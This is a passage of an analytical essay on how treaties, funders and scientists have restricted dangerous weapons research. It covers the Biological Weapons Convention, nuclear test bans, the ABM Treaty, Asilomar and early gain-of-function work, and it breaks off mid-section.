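The disarmament chapter of SIPRI's 1971 volume on prevention, written mainly by the institute's director, Robert Neild, said there was no reason not to outlaw research on chemical and biological weapons. The ban would target the systematic search for new warfare agents, not peaceful science that happens to turn up something dangerous. Hardly anyone carries out such a search unless a government commissions it, so the work would stop if governments stopped paying. The chapter warned that continued research might produce more attractive weapons and set off a race between countries.

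The argument is persuasive about offensive programmes, which do depend on government money, but weaker about defensive ones. The same chapter concedes that defensive research may include looking for possible new agents and testing whether they would work, and that at this point it is indistinguishable from offensive research. A ban would therefore have to either stop defensive work that governments were unwilling to give up or allow it based on its purpose, which outsiders cannot see. SIPRI's fallback was to make defensive work as open and international as possible, with help from the World Health Organization. This would have avoided the need to settle where research ends, but military laboratories would have had to give up much of their secrecy.

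The missing ban on research matters more because, as Goldblat warns, a country that has developed an agent can rapidly produce it in significant quantities. It could therefore do the difficult scientific work as defensive research, keep small cultures and wait for a crisis before making more. Until then, its stocks would be too small to look suspicious. If its aim was hostile, it would still be breaking the treaty, since the ban on development has no minimum amount, but another government would need evidence of that aim.

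The treaty's review conferences, held roughly every five years, have tried to clarify one part of the boundary. In the 1990s the parties agreed that open-air experiments with pathogens or toxins harmful to people, animals or plants are inconsistent with Article I if they have no prophylactic, protective or other peaceful justification. This helps because satellites or neighbours may notice an outdoor test, while laboratory work is hidden. But the rule still depends on purpose, so a government could defend a release as a test of its detectors. The rule also does not cover tests with harmless microbes, which armies have long used as stand-ins for dangerous ones.

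### The Soviet programme after 1975

The Soviet Union was one of the BWC's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official records. It stated that it had none of the biological agents or weapons the treaty prohibits, but Goldblat notes that this turned out to be untrue.

The treaty took effect in March 1975, while the Soviet Union was enlarging its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. Its scientists altered bacteria to resist antibiotics, and it had factories that could begin mass-producing agents if war approached. Even an anthrax leak from a military plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979 did not give Western governments a clear picture of the programme. They learned much more when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to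 Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the programme in 1992.

This clearly violated the treaty, because no peaceful purpose could justify producing agents to fill weapons, and the treaty also bans the weapons. A ban on research would have added one more violation.

The lack of a research ban made the Soviet programme easier to disguise. Foreign governments that heard about genetic work on plague or anthrax at a Soviet institute could not treat it as proof of a breach, since many countries study both diseases. Even so, a purpose-based ban like Britain's would probably not have changed much. Biopreparat would have described the research as medical, as it did with its other work, and nobody had the right to inspect it.

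### The American projects revealed in 2001

The dispute over American biodefence was harder to settle, because once the projects became public, the United States acknowledged the work and said it was legal. In September 2001 the New York Times described three secret projects. The Central Intelligence Agency had built and tested a model of a Soviet bomblet for spreading bacteria, to learn how well it would work. A Pentagon agency had set up a small production plant in Nevada with equipment bought on the open market, to see whether terrorists could do the same, and had used it to make harmless bacteria. The Pentagon was also planning to reproduce a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had genetically altered, to find out whether the American vaccine worked against it.

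The government defended all three projects as protective. A country cannot design detectors and vaccines without knowing what it may face, and the paragraph on agents expressly allows protective work. The Nevada plant had made nothing dangerous, and testing a vaccine would take only a small amount of anthrax. Officials also maintained the model bomblet was not a working weapon.

Critics concentrated on the bomblet because the exception for prophylactic, protective and other peaceful purposes appears in the paragraph on agents but not in the paragraph on weapons. They argued that a state may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but may not build a biological bomb for any reason. Defenders replied that the paragraph on weapons also depends on purpose, since it covers only items designed to use agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", and that the CIA had built its model to study a threat.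 Government lawyers had disagreed about this before the projects became public.

An earlier American statement makes the defence more awkward. When Switzerland joined the BWC, it reserved the right to decide for itself which equipment the treaty covered. Goldblat recounts that the United States objected to states making such decisions unilaterally. It said the ban covered items whose design showed that they could only be used for the prohibited purpose, or that they were intended to be capable of it. A copy of a Soviet germ bomblet comes close to that description, even if its builders did not intend to attack anyone.

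The anthrax project and the Nevada plant seem defensible under the convention's text, and the bomblet much less so, but all three would have looked alarming if Iran or Russia had done the same in secret. Parties had agreed in 1991 to report their defensive programmes to one another every year, and critics complained that the United States had left these projects out. The BWC's negotiators had left open what defensive work could include. Britain said in 1969 that its draft would still let countries prepare passive defences, but according to SIPRI's history, it did not make clear whether they could develop new warfare agents for that purpose.

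### Why there is no inspection body

Britain decided at the outset that normal verification was impossible. It explained in its 1968 paper that medicine and veterinary science needed the same organisms as weapons did, and that people could produce them quickly and cheaply in makeshift facilities. The British delegation said that a fully effective verification system was "beyond the wit of man". In a written answer of November 1969, printed in Hansard, the minister George Thomson said that inspectors would have to intrude so far that many states would find it "politically unacceptable", and that even this would provide no guarantee against secret production.

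The Soviet Union and its allies were at least as hostile to inspection. They argued that outsiders would have to station "a controller in every pharmacy, drug store, garage" where someone might make chemical or biological weapons, and preferred to leave control to national governments.

Sweden was more hopeful. In 1968 it suggested starting with open exchanges of information and regular reports on research, stocks and staff. If something looked wrong, other countries could ask questions, and a state under suspicion could clear itself by supplying information or inviting inspectors. Sweden thought visits to laboratories would not be too difficult to arrange, particularly for biological weapons. It hoped the whole process could resemble the IAEA's nuclear safeguards.

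The United States had a different reason for doing without inspection. It said biological weapons were a poor deterrent, because answering a germ attack with another would not be rational, and of little use on a battlefield, because their effects take days to appear. It would therefore give them up even if another country secretly kept some. It considered chemical weapons militarily useful, however, and insisted on inspection before it would renounce those. So the BWC has no inspectors partly because checking was hard and partly because its main sponsors thought they could tolerate cheating. The Soviet programme showed that a major power could seriously disagree about the military value of these weapons.

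The treaty instead provides for consultation between the parties and a right to complain to the Security Council. Goldblat finds this weak. A complaint must include "all possible evidence", which few countries can collect in a foreign laboratory, and any of the five permanent members can veto action against itself or an ally.

### The failed protocol and the talks of 2026

After the Cold War, the parties tried to add the missing inspections. The Federation of American Scientists records that a special conference in September 1994 created the Ad Hoc Group to draft proposals for strengthening the convention. By the spring of 2001, the group's chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a complete draft of a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty. Under the protocol, countries would have declared their biodefence programmes and other important facilities. A new organisation would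 have visited some of these sites and could also have investigated suspected violations.

The United States rejected the protocol in July 2001. Its negotiators argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat, because a state could hide illegal work at an undeclared site or clean up before anyone arrived. They also argued that visitors might learn the secrets of American biodefence and of drug companies. Thomson had made much the same objection in 1969, that inspections would be intrusive and still provide no guarantee. A few weeks after the rejection, the New York Times revealed the three biodefence projects and reported officials as saying that the need to keep such work secret was a significant reason for it.

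Supporters of the protocol expected declarations to give other countries something to check against their own intelligence, and visits to make a false declaration riskier. They did not claim that visits would detect every violation. Their argument is reasonable, especially for a programme as large as the Soviet one, which needed factories and thousands of staff. It is less convincing for a few scientists with small cultures. On the final day of the review conference in December 2001, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. The conference broke up without a result, and the parties did not negotiate verification again for two decades.

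They put the subject back on the agenda at the 2022 review conference, which created a Working Group on strengthening the convention. CBW Events (2026), which reports on biological and chemical weapons meetings, lists compliance and verification among the group's seven topics. The group is also meant to recommend how to set up two permanent mechanisms, one to review developments in science and technology and one to help countries cooperate on peaceful biology. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) reports only modest progress on the last day of the February session.

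The next session, from 17 to 21 August 2026, went better. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) says that delegates agreed on almost all the remaining points about what future discussions of verification might cover, partly by borrowing the language of Article I. Most of the draft report was marked as agreed. Even complete agreement on those points would only define the subjects for further talks. The text does not create an inspectorate or give anyone a right to enter a laboratory.

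Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was still optimistic, but that without an agreement the process "risks imploding". Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, says some individual delegates were already wondering whether a different forum might work better. He considers the Geneva Protocol an obvious choice, since investigations of alleged use would fit within it. However, the protocol covers only use, so checks on development would fall outside it. The Working Group has one five-day session left, in December 2026, before its mandate expires.

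## When did nuclear agreements restrict development itself?

The Biological Weapons Convention leaves research free partly because hostile and peaceful work look much alike inside a laboratory. Nuclear negotiators sometimes avoided this problem by forbidding an activity whatever its aim. In 1946 the United States proposed to take bomb research away from every government, but the plan never took effect. Later treaties banned nuclear explosions and work on several kinds of missile defence. These treaties mostly restricted development at stages that other countries could detect from outside.

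### The 1946 plan for an international monopoly

In early 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, set out to write a policy on the international control of atomic energy. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the committee enlisted five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as their technical expert. The consultants produced the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

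The consultants thought inspection alone would fail. A reactor that supplies power can also make plutonium, and they saw no way for inspectors to be reasonably sure that a government was not diverting the plutonium to bombs. They therefore proposed that an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, own and operate the dangerous parts of the industry, and that no government run them.

An activity counted as dangerous if it solved any of the three main problems of making a bomb: obtaining the raw materials, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, and turning that material into a weapon. Dangerous activities included uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium production, and research and development on atomic explosives. Work counted as safe if it could not physically contribute to a weapon, even if the people doing it wanted it to. For example, hospitals could use radioactive tracers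 freely, and universities could run small research reactors under licence.

The consultants also classed one type of power reactor as safe, though with less confidence. It would run on "denatured" fuel, which they believed nobody could readily use in a bomb without first restoring it through a difficult process. They estimated that a country diverting the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs. They expected the line between safe and dangerous to move as the technology changed.

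This rule was activity-based, which the consultants considered one of its great advantages. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says that "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". If countries may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine has to work out where the ore is going. But if only the Authority may mine, any other mine is a violation, and the inspector can raise the alarm at once. The consultants argued that a secret programme large enough to matter would need so many large, unusual operations, from the mine to the finished bomb, that no government could hide it.

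That argument is strong for mines and enrichment plants but much weaker for research on explosives, since a few physicists calculating how to compress plutonium need neither. The consultants hoped that the Authority's scientists would hear about such work through regular contact with national laboratories. Controlling the material also limited the danger, because a government with a bomb design still needed plutonium to build the bomb.

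The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that research on atomic explosives continue, with the international Atomic Development Authority doing it. The report argued that the science was new and that it would be dangerous to remain ignorant of what was possible. If someone discovered that another material could explode, the Authority would need to know first so that it could extend the controls. Doing research would also help the Authority attract better scientists than a pure police force could.

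Bernard Baruch, a financier and presidential adviser, presented the American proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept most of the consultants' scheme and gave the Authority the "sole and exclusive right" to conduct research on atomic explosives. Other atomic research would stay open to nations and their citizens under licence. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. He warned that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months.

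### Why the plan failed

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban the production, possession and use of nuclear weapons, and only then discuss how to check compliance. The United States refused to give up its bombs before controls were working, because it was demobilising its conventional forces and believed Soviet troops threatened Europe. Gromyko also rejected any limit on the veto. On 31 December the commission approved its report on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could go no further, however, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

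Baruch's changes were partly to blame. In *The Race to Nonproliferation*, an article from the Los Alamos laboratory, Summerscales (2026) describes the Soviets as cautiously interested in the earlier report and calls the veto clause onerous. Oppenheimer thought Baruch's version was a negotiating position and could not be the basis for an agreement.

Soviet documents suggest that a gentler proposal would probably have failed too. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. In November 1946 he approved a Soviet proposal for permanent international inspection, after a scientific adviser warned that Moscow seemed to oppose verification altogether. But Gromyko wrote forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood that Truman would not give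 up his either.

The plan also assumed that uranium ore was rare enough for one organisation to control, and its designers could not have known that this was wrong. By the 1950s, Summerscales notes, geologists had found the ore to be far more abundant, so a monopoly on mining was no longer workable. The IAEA, founded in 1957, received a much weaker version of the Authority's role, with no monopoly on any research.

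### Castle Bravo and the danger to bystanders

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a new hydrogen bomb design, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) says the planners expected an explosion of 6 megatons (six million tons of TNT) and got 15. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the prediction as 6 to 7. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, the designers had underestimated how much the bomb's lithium fuel would add to the explosion. Details of the miscalculation were still secret sixty years later.

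The bomb exploded on a coral reef and threw a huge amount of radioactive debris into the air. About five hours later, powder began to fall on Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away. Many people there took it for snow, and some played in it and ate it. American forces evacuated 236 islanders, but the National Security Archive notes that those on Rongelap and Uterik waited two days to be evacuated.

The fallout also reached 23 Japanese fishermen on a boat called the Lucky Dragon, which had been 14 miles outside the US Navy's declared danger zone. The Navy had drawn the zone to keep out spies rather than to protect anyone's health. Later research put the fishermen's exposure at 290 roentgens of radiation, compared with a limit of 3.9 for American atomic workers. One fisherman died that September of liver ailments that the radiation may have made worse. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency describes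 Bravo as the only American nuclear test that promptly harmed civilians.

The islanders and the fishermen were hurt by a test done to develop a weapon, so a ban on using hydrogen bombs in war would not have protected them. The accident also shows why such tests are hard to make safe. Designers need to know roughly how powerful a device will be to decide how far away people should be, but they run the test because they do not know exactly how the device will behave.

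India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing within weeks, and representatives of the Marshall Islands petitioned the United Nations to end the tests there. The U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a moratorium. They argued that the United States had a lead in nuclear technology, though they could not tell how large it was, and that the Soviet Union could catch up by breaking the moratorium. The United States went on testing in the Marshall Islands until 1958. Public anger over fallout contributed to the Partial Test Ban of 1963, nine years after Nehru's call.

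### Three inspections or seven

By the early 1960s the two governments were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests, and underground explosions were the main difficulty. Tests in the atmosphere are hard to hide because wind carries the debris across borders. Washington learned of the first Soviet bomb in 1949 when an American aircraft collected radioactive dust from it over the Pacific. An explosion deep underground may release no debris, and seismologists could not always distinguish its tremors from those of an earthquake.

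The obvious solution was to let inspectors visit the site of a suspicious tremor. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year while Washington asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about how inspectors would work and the wording of the treaty. Moscow worried that inspectors would spy, and they could indeed have seen a good deal while travelling to a remote test site.

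As a rough calculation, suppose that 50 doubtful tremors occur in the Soviet Union in a year, that five of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose which to visit at random. Seven visits would give them about a 55% chance of reaching at least one test site, and three visits about 28%. Real inspectors would do better, since they would start with the most suspicious tremors, but neither figure is close to certainty. The threat of discovery might still deter a government that would suffer badly from being caught once. Daley says that neither seven nor three came from a seismologist, and that each reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept.

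The negotiators gave up on a comprehensive test ban and settled in 1963 for a treaty that left out underground tests. It created no inspectorate, and each party relied on its own aircraft, satellites and listening stations to detect explosions in the atmosphere, in space or under water.

The inspection dispute was probably not the only reason for the gap. Both countries wanted to keep improving their weapons, and President Kennedy won the Joint Chiefs' support for the treaty partly by promising an active programme of underground tests. The Brookings account puts the American total at 1,030 tests, most of them underground. The treaty did much to protect bystanders from fallout but little to slow weapons development.

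### Limits on underground tests

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union further agreed to keep underground weapon tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. A companion treaty in 1976 applied the same limit to individual peaceful explosions. To check compliance, each side had to estimate the size of an explosion from the tremor it caused, which depends partly on the rock. The hard rock at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan carried the shock better than the rock in Nevada, so formulas based on Nevada tended to make Soviet tests look bigger than they were. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding the limit. Scientists from each country measured a test at the other's site in 1988, and the two treaties took effect in 1990 with new rules for on-site measurement.

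The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would extend the 1963 ban to every underground nuclear explosion. Its preamble expresses the hope of ending the development of advanced new types of nuclear weapon, and the treaty pursues that aim by banning the explosions that designers have traditionally relied on.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories around the world to detect nuclear explosions. Most of the stations are seismic. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, while an earthquake usually comes from rock sliding along a fault, so the two produce different mixtures of waves. Analysts are much better at telling them apart than they were in 1963. Other stations record sound in the oceans, record very low-pitched sound in the air, or sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The network's designers aimed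 to detect explosions of about one kiloton anywhere, and in many places it can detect smaller ones. In 2006, when the network was still incomplete, it detected North Korea's first test, which was probably below one kiloton.

If the data are ambiguous, the treaty lets a party request an inspection of the site, which 30 of the 51 members of an executive council must approve. It sets no annual quota of inspections, the issue that divided Kennedy and Khrushchev. Nobody can request an inspection yet because, as of 2026, the treaty is not in force. It requires ratification by 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors when it was drafted. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but did not ratify, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. An interim organisation in Vienna runs the monitoring network. International law generally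 requires a country that has signed a treaty not to defeat its purpose while ratification is pending, but this obligation is weaker than those of full membership.

The treaty still allows much weapons work. Scientists may simulate explosions on supercomputers and use powerful lasers to study matter at extreme temperatures. They may also carry out subcritical experiments, in which ordinary explosives compress plutonium without setting off a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States stopped explosive testing in 1992 and has since relied on such work to check that its ageing weapons are reliable. By contrast, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barred the country from computer modelling of nuclear explosive devices, which is routine in American weapons laboratories.

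India objected to the nuclear test ban in 1996, arguing that a country that had already conducted more than a thousand tests could keep improving its weapons in the laboratory, while others could not. The objection has some merit, because simulations are much more useful when designers can compare them with real test results. But even experienced designers may hesitate to rely on a radically new weapon they have never tested, so the ban probably also restricts development by the established powers, though less than it restricts newcomers.

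The treaty also does not define a nuclear explosion. The United States holds that the treaty forbids any experiment that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. Since 2019, American officials have accused Russia of not meeting this standard, which Russia denies. An explosion equal to a few kilograms of TNT inside a steel vessel is far too small for the monitoring stations to detect reliably, so at this scale the ban depends mostly on trust and on each country's own intelligence gathering.

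### The ABM Treaty and the start of field testing

The clearest ban on development in a nuclear treaty concerned defences against missiles, in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) quotes Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, defending the treaty to Congress in June 1972. He argued that if each side built a national shield, the other would add missiles and warheads to get through it, so limiting defences would also reduce the incentive to deploy more offensive weapons.

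The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two small defensive sites each, which a protocol cut to one in 1974. Article V banned the development, testing and deployment of systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. The drafters restricted development and testing as well as deployment because a country that had already developed and tested a mobile system could leave the treaty and deploy it quickly, giving its rival little time to respond. Work on fixed, land-based systems remained legal at agreed test ranges.

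Neither government wanted foreign inspectors in its missile laboratories, so although the treaty used the word "develop", it did not restrict laboratory work. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in 1972 that the ban on development began when a prototype or experimental model moved from the laboratory to field testing. An important reason for not restricting earlier work was that neither side could verify it by national technical means, such as satellites and radars.

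The negotiators also tried to describe testing by events an outsider could observe. The *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) include an American explanation of testing "in an ABM mode". A missile would count as tested in this way if, for example, it flew against a target that followed the path of a long-range ballistic missile, or if it climbed higher than ordinary air defence required. A radar would count if it tracked such a target re-entering the atmosphere. The other side could see most of this from a distance without knowing the engineers' intentions. The Americans listed the existing test ranges as White Sands in New Mexico, Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific and Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan, and the Soviet delegation replied that each country could identify them by its own means.

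### The dispute over the Strategic Defense Initiative

In 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme on defences against nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Many of the proposed defences involved lasers, particle beams or rockets in space. Under the accepted reading of Article V, the United States could study them in the laboratory but could not field-test a space-based system or component. In 1985 the administration announced a broader reading, under which the ban on development and testing applied only to kinds of technology that existed in 1972.

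The dispute was largely about Agreed Statement D, which says that if systems "based on other physical principles" appear in the future, the parties will discuss specific limits on them. Holmes and Weinrod (1987) argued in *Weighing the Evidence*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, that this statement would be pointless if Article V already covered new technologies. Article II defines an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, and they read this as a complete list. They also noted that Statement D mentions deployment but not development or testing, although the drafters mentioned all three elsewhere when they wanted to restrict them. Smith himself had told the Senate that systems based on new principles could be deployed only if the treaty was amended, which seemed to leave development and testing unrestricted.

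Supporters of the traditional reading replied that Article II defines an ABM system by its function, which is to counter strategic ballistic missiles, and that the word "currently" introduces the equipment that performed this function in 1972. On this reading, a laser in space that shoots down missiles is an ABM system, and Article V bans its development. Statement D still has a purpose, because it begins by referring to Article III, which governs the permitted fixed sites on land. Statement D prevents a country from replacing the interceptors at those sites with lasers unless the other side agrees, but lets it develop and test such lasers at its ranges.

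The traditional reading seems the better one. It fits the opening words of Statement D and explains why Smith could speak of developing new technologies without contradicting Article V. It also fits the treaty's purpose better, because a ban on space weapons that exempted every new type would not have achieved much. Holmes and Weinrod are right that the drafting was poor, and they mention a 1972 memo in which John Rhinelander, a member of the American negotiating team, raised concerns about the treaty's imprecise language. But Burr reports that criticism from participants in the talks badly damaged the broad reading's credibility. Congress restricted money for tests that depended on the broad reading, and the Clinton administration formally returned to the traditional one.

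Even the traditional reading left engineers considerable room. Since the treaty banned testing of "components", the Reagan administration designed experiments around what it called subcomponents or adjuncts, which could not do a component's job. One experiment put heat-sensing telescopes on a modified Boeing 767 to track warheads and distinguish them from decoys. This was legal as long as the telescopes did not perform as well as a real missile-defence sensor. Holmes and Weinrod counted thirteen such projects in 1987, and complained that the limits on power and performance made the results less useful. Their complaint is good evidence that the treaty slowed some work, since they wanted the limits removed.

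By 2001 President George W. Bush wanted to build a national missile defence. His administration did not try to revive the broad reading and openly acknowledged that its plans went beyond what the treaty allowed. Burr notes that the administration postponed tests that autumn because they could have violated the treaty, and that Pentagon lawyers agreed the tests were inconsistent with it. The United States gave the required six months' notice in December and left the treaty in June 2002.

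### How much visibility explains

The accepted agreements restricted a country's work starting at roughly the point where other countries could observe it. Smith gave verification as one reason the ABM Treaty did this. Similarly, the test bans first covered explosions that spread debris across borders, and extended to all underground tests only after seismology had improved.

Visibility was not the only factor, because governments also had to think they could do without the work they banned. By 1974 both superpowers could detect large underground explosions, but they still permitted tests ten times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb because they wanted to keep developing weapons. The United States could observe Russian missile tests in 2002 as well as it could observe Soviet ones in 1972, but its interest in missile defence had changed.

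The 1946 plan was the exception because it would have covered bomb research that outsiders could not see. Its designers wanted an international organisation to do this research itself instead of policing it from a distance. The organisation would have employed some of the best scientists in the field and controlled the uranium that any rival would need.

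## How has research that is dangerous in itself been controlled?

Some research can harm outsiders even if nobody uses the result as a weapon. The weapons treaties mostly don't cover such work, so control has been left to the scientists who do it, the agencies that fund it and the safety committees at their institutions. Restraint has been easiest when the scientists agreed about the danger and depended on the same funder. It has rarely extended to private companies, foreign laboratories or secret military programmes.

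### The fear that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might make hydrogen in the air and water fuse into helium. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) explains that the fusion would release more energy and might then spread through the whole atmosphere. Nitrogen, which makes up most of the air, became the main concern. Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind", a remark reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

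The Manhattan Project's own physicists checked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, doubted it from the start. Teller gave the detailed calculation to Emil Konopinski, who concluded that a bomb could not ignite the air. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes Bethe's 1991 account of this and adds that further calculations by Bethe and Teller appeared to confirm the result.

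The calculation compared how fast burning air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy as radiation. If the losses were larger, the reaction would die out. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a report dated August 1946, a year after the first test. They divided the losses by the gains to get a "safety factor", which had to stay above one. Its lowest value was only about 1.6, but at temperatures far beyond what any planned bomb could produce. They thought it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and the experimental data were poor.

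No outside body had a say, because the project was secret. Congress and the public could not object to a risk they had never heard of, and everyone who checked the calculation was also working on the bomb. The physicists had a strong reason to be careful, since they would have died with everyone else, and they were right that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. But James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior adviser to the project, was surprised by the length of the flash at the first test and briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire. Designers at the same laboratory later badly underestimated the power of Castle Bravo, so the fact that the physicists were right in 1945 is not a strong argument for letting a project check itself.

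### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military biological plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat, while American officials suspected an accident at the plant.

The KGB confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, kept tissue samples and notes from the autopsies. The worst damage was in the lymph nodes of the chest, which suggests that the victims had inhaled the spores. Anthrax from infected meat usually begins in the gut.

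Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had earlier found the Soviet explanation of contaminated meat plausible, took a team to the city in 1992. They interviewed survivors and relatives and mapped where the victims had been during the day. Most had been in a narrow strip running about 4 kilometres south from the plant. Farm animals had died along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away, and weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. Contaminated meat was unlikely to have produced this pattern, and the team concluded in 1994 that spores from the plant had caused the outbreak.

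It is less clear what went wrong inside. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet weapons programme, wrote that one shift had removed a clogged filter and the next had started the machinery without a replacement, but he was not there at the time.

The Biological Weapons Convention already banned the plant's work, so the problem was enforcement. Only the Soviet authorities could have stopped the work or required better safety, and they were hiding it. They did not even tell the city's doctors what they were treating.

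### The influenza that came back in 1977

The H1N1 type of influenza stopped circulating in people in 1957 and returned in 1977. According to *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences*, scientists in China isolated the virus in May or June of that year, and its genes were almost identical to those of strains from 1950. Someone had probably kept the virus in a freezer, because influenza changes constantly as it spreads, and 27 years of unnoticed circulation would have made it look quite different.

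The two main explanations for how the virus escaped are an accidental release during laboratory work and a trial of a live vaccine. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* attributes the outbreak to a laboratory accident, while the paper on frozen sequences allows for either. Many, but not all, samples of the virus were sensitive to temperature, a trait that developers of live vaccines select for to weaken a virus. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* cautions that nobody has confirmed these theories. Human handling of a stored virus explains the genetics far better than natural survival does, but the evidence does not identify an institution or settle whether a trial was involved.

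The illness was mostly mild in the young people who caught it most often, and estimates of the deaths vary widely. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* recounts that in April 1976, shortly before the outbreak, experts at a World Health Organization meeting heard that several investigators outside Western Europe planned to make and test live vaccines from a different H1N1 strain. The experts urged extreme caution with these vaccines, but they could only advise. A similar mistake occurred in 2005, when laboratories in 18 countries received samples of H2N2, an influenza that had not circulated since 1968, in kits meant to test their skills. Health agencies had to ask the laboratories to destroy the samples.

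### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy this "recombinant DNA" inside bacteria. Nobody knew whether a common gut bacterium carrying genes from, say, a tumour virus might infect laboratory staff and spread.

In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. These included giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself. The letter also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of such work, to write guidelines. The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, scientists respected it.

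About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume under graded containment, with stricter precautions for experiments estimated to be riskier. Low-risk experiments needed little more than good laboratory practice, while high-risk ones needed a sealed laboratory and weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside it. The most dangerous experiments would stay on hold.

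In June 1976 NIH turned these principles into guidelines, with four levels of physical containment and a list of forbidden experiments. Local safety committees reviewed projects, and NIH could withdraw an institution's funding. The guidelines are still a condition of funding and apply only to institutions with NIH support, according to NIH's summary of proposed changes (NIH, 2026). Private companies could ignore them, although several promised to comply. In 1977 and 1978 Congress considered bills that would have covered everyone, but it passed none. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance that also covered private laboratories, after its council had obtained a temporary halt to the riskier work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

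Researchers mostly followed the guidelines. In 1977, however, a San Francisco group racing to copy the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified, and later destroyed the material. Tests showed that the weakened bacteria survived poorly outside the laboratory, and no known outbreak resulted from the research. NIH began to relax the rules in the late 1970s and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s.

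James Watson, who signed Berg's letter, later regretted it and thought the danger had been imaginary. But nobody had the data to know that in 1974, and most of the postponed work was delayed only until the rules were ready. The pause was probably easier to keep because the field was small and depended heavily on public grants. Neither the pause nor the rules could constrain the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, which was altering bacteria in the same period.

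NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), issued in August, proposes replacing the guidelines with a policy that also covers other biohazards, such as natural pathogens and toxins. The policy would still bind only institutions that receive NIH funding. The comment period closed in October, and NIH had not adopted the policy by late November.

### Gain-of-function research on influenza

H5N1 bird influenza killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. *Rethinking Gain-of-Function Experiments in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes how two laboratories set out to learn whether it could evolve to do so. Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin both produced viruses that passed through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for human influenza. This was gain-of-function research,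 which gives a pathogen new abilities.

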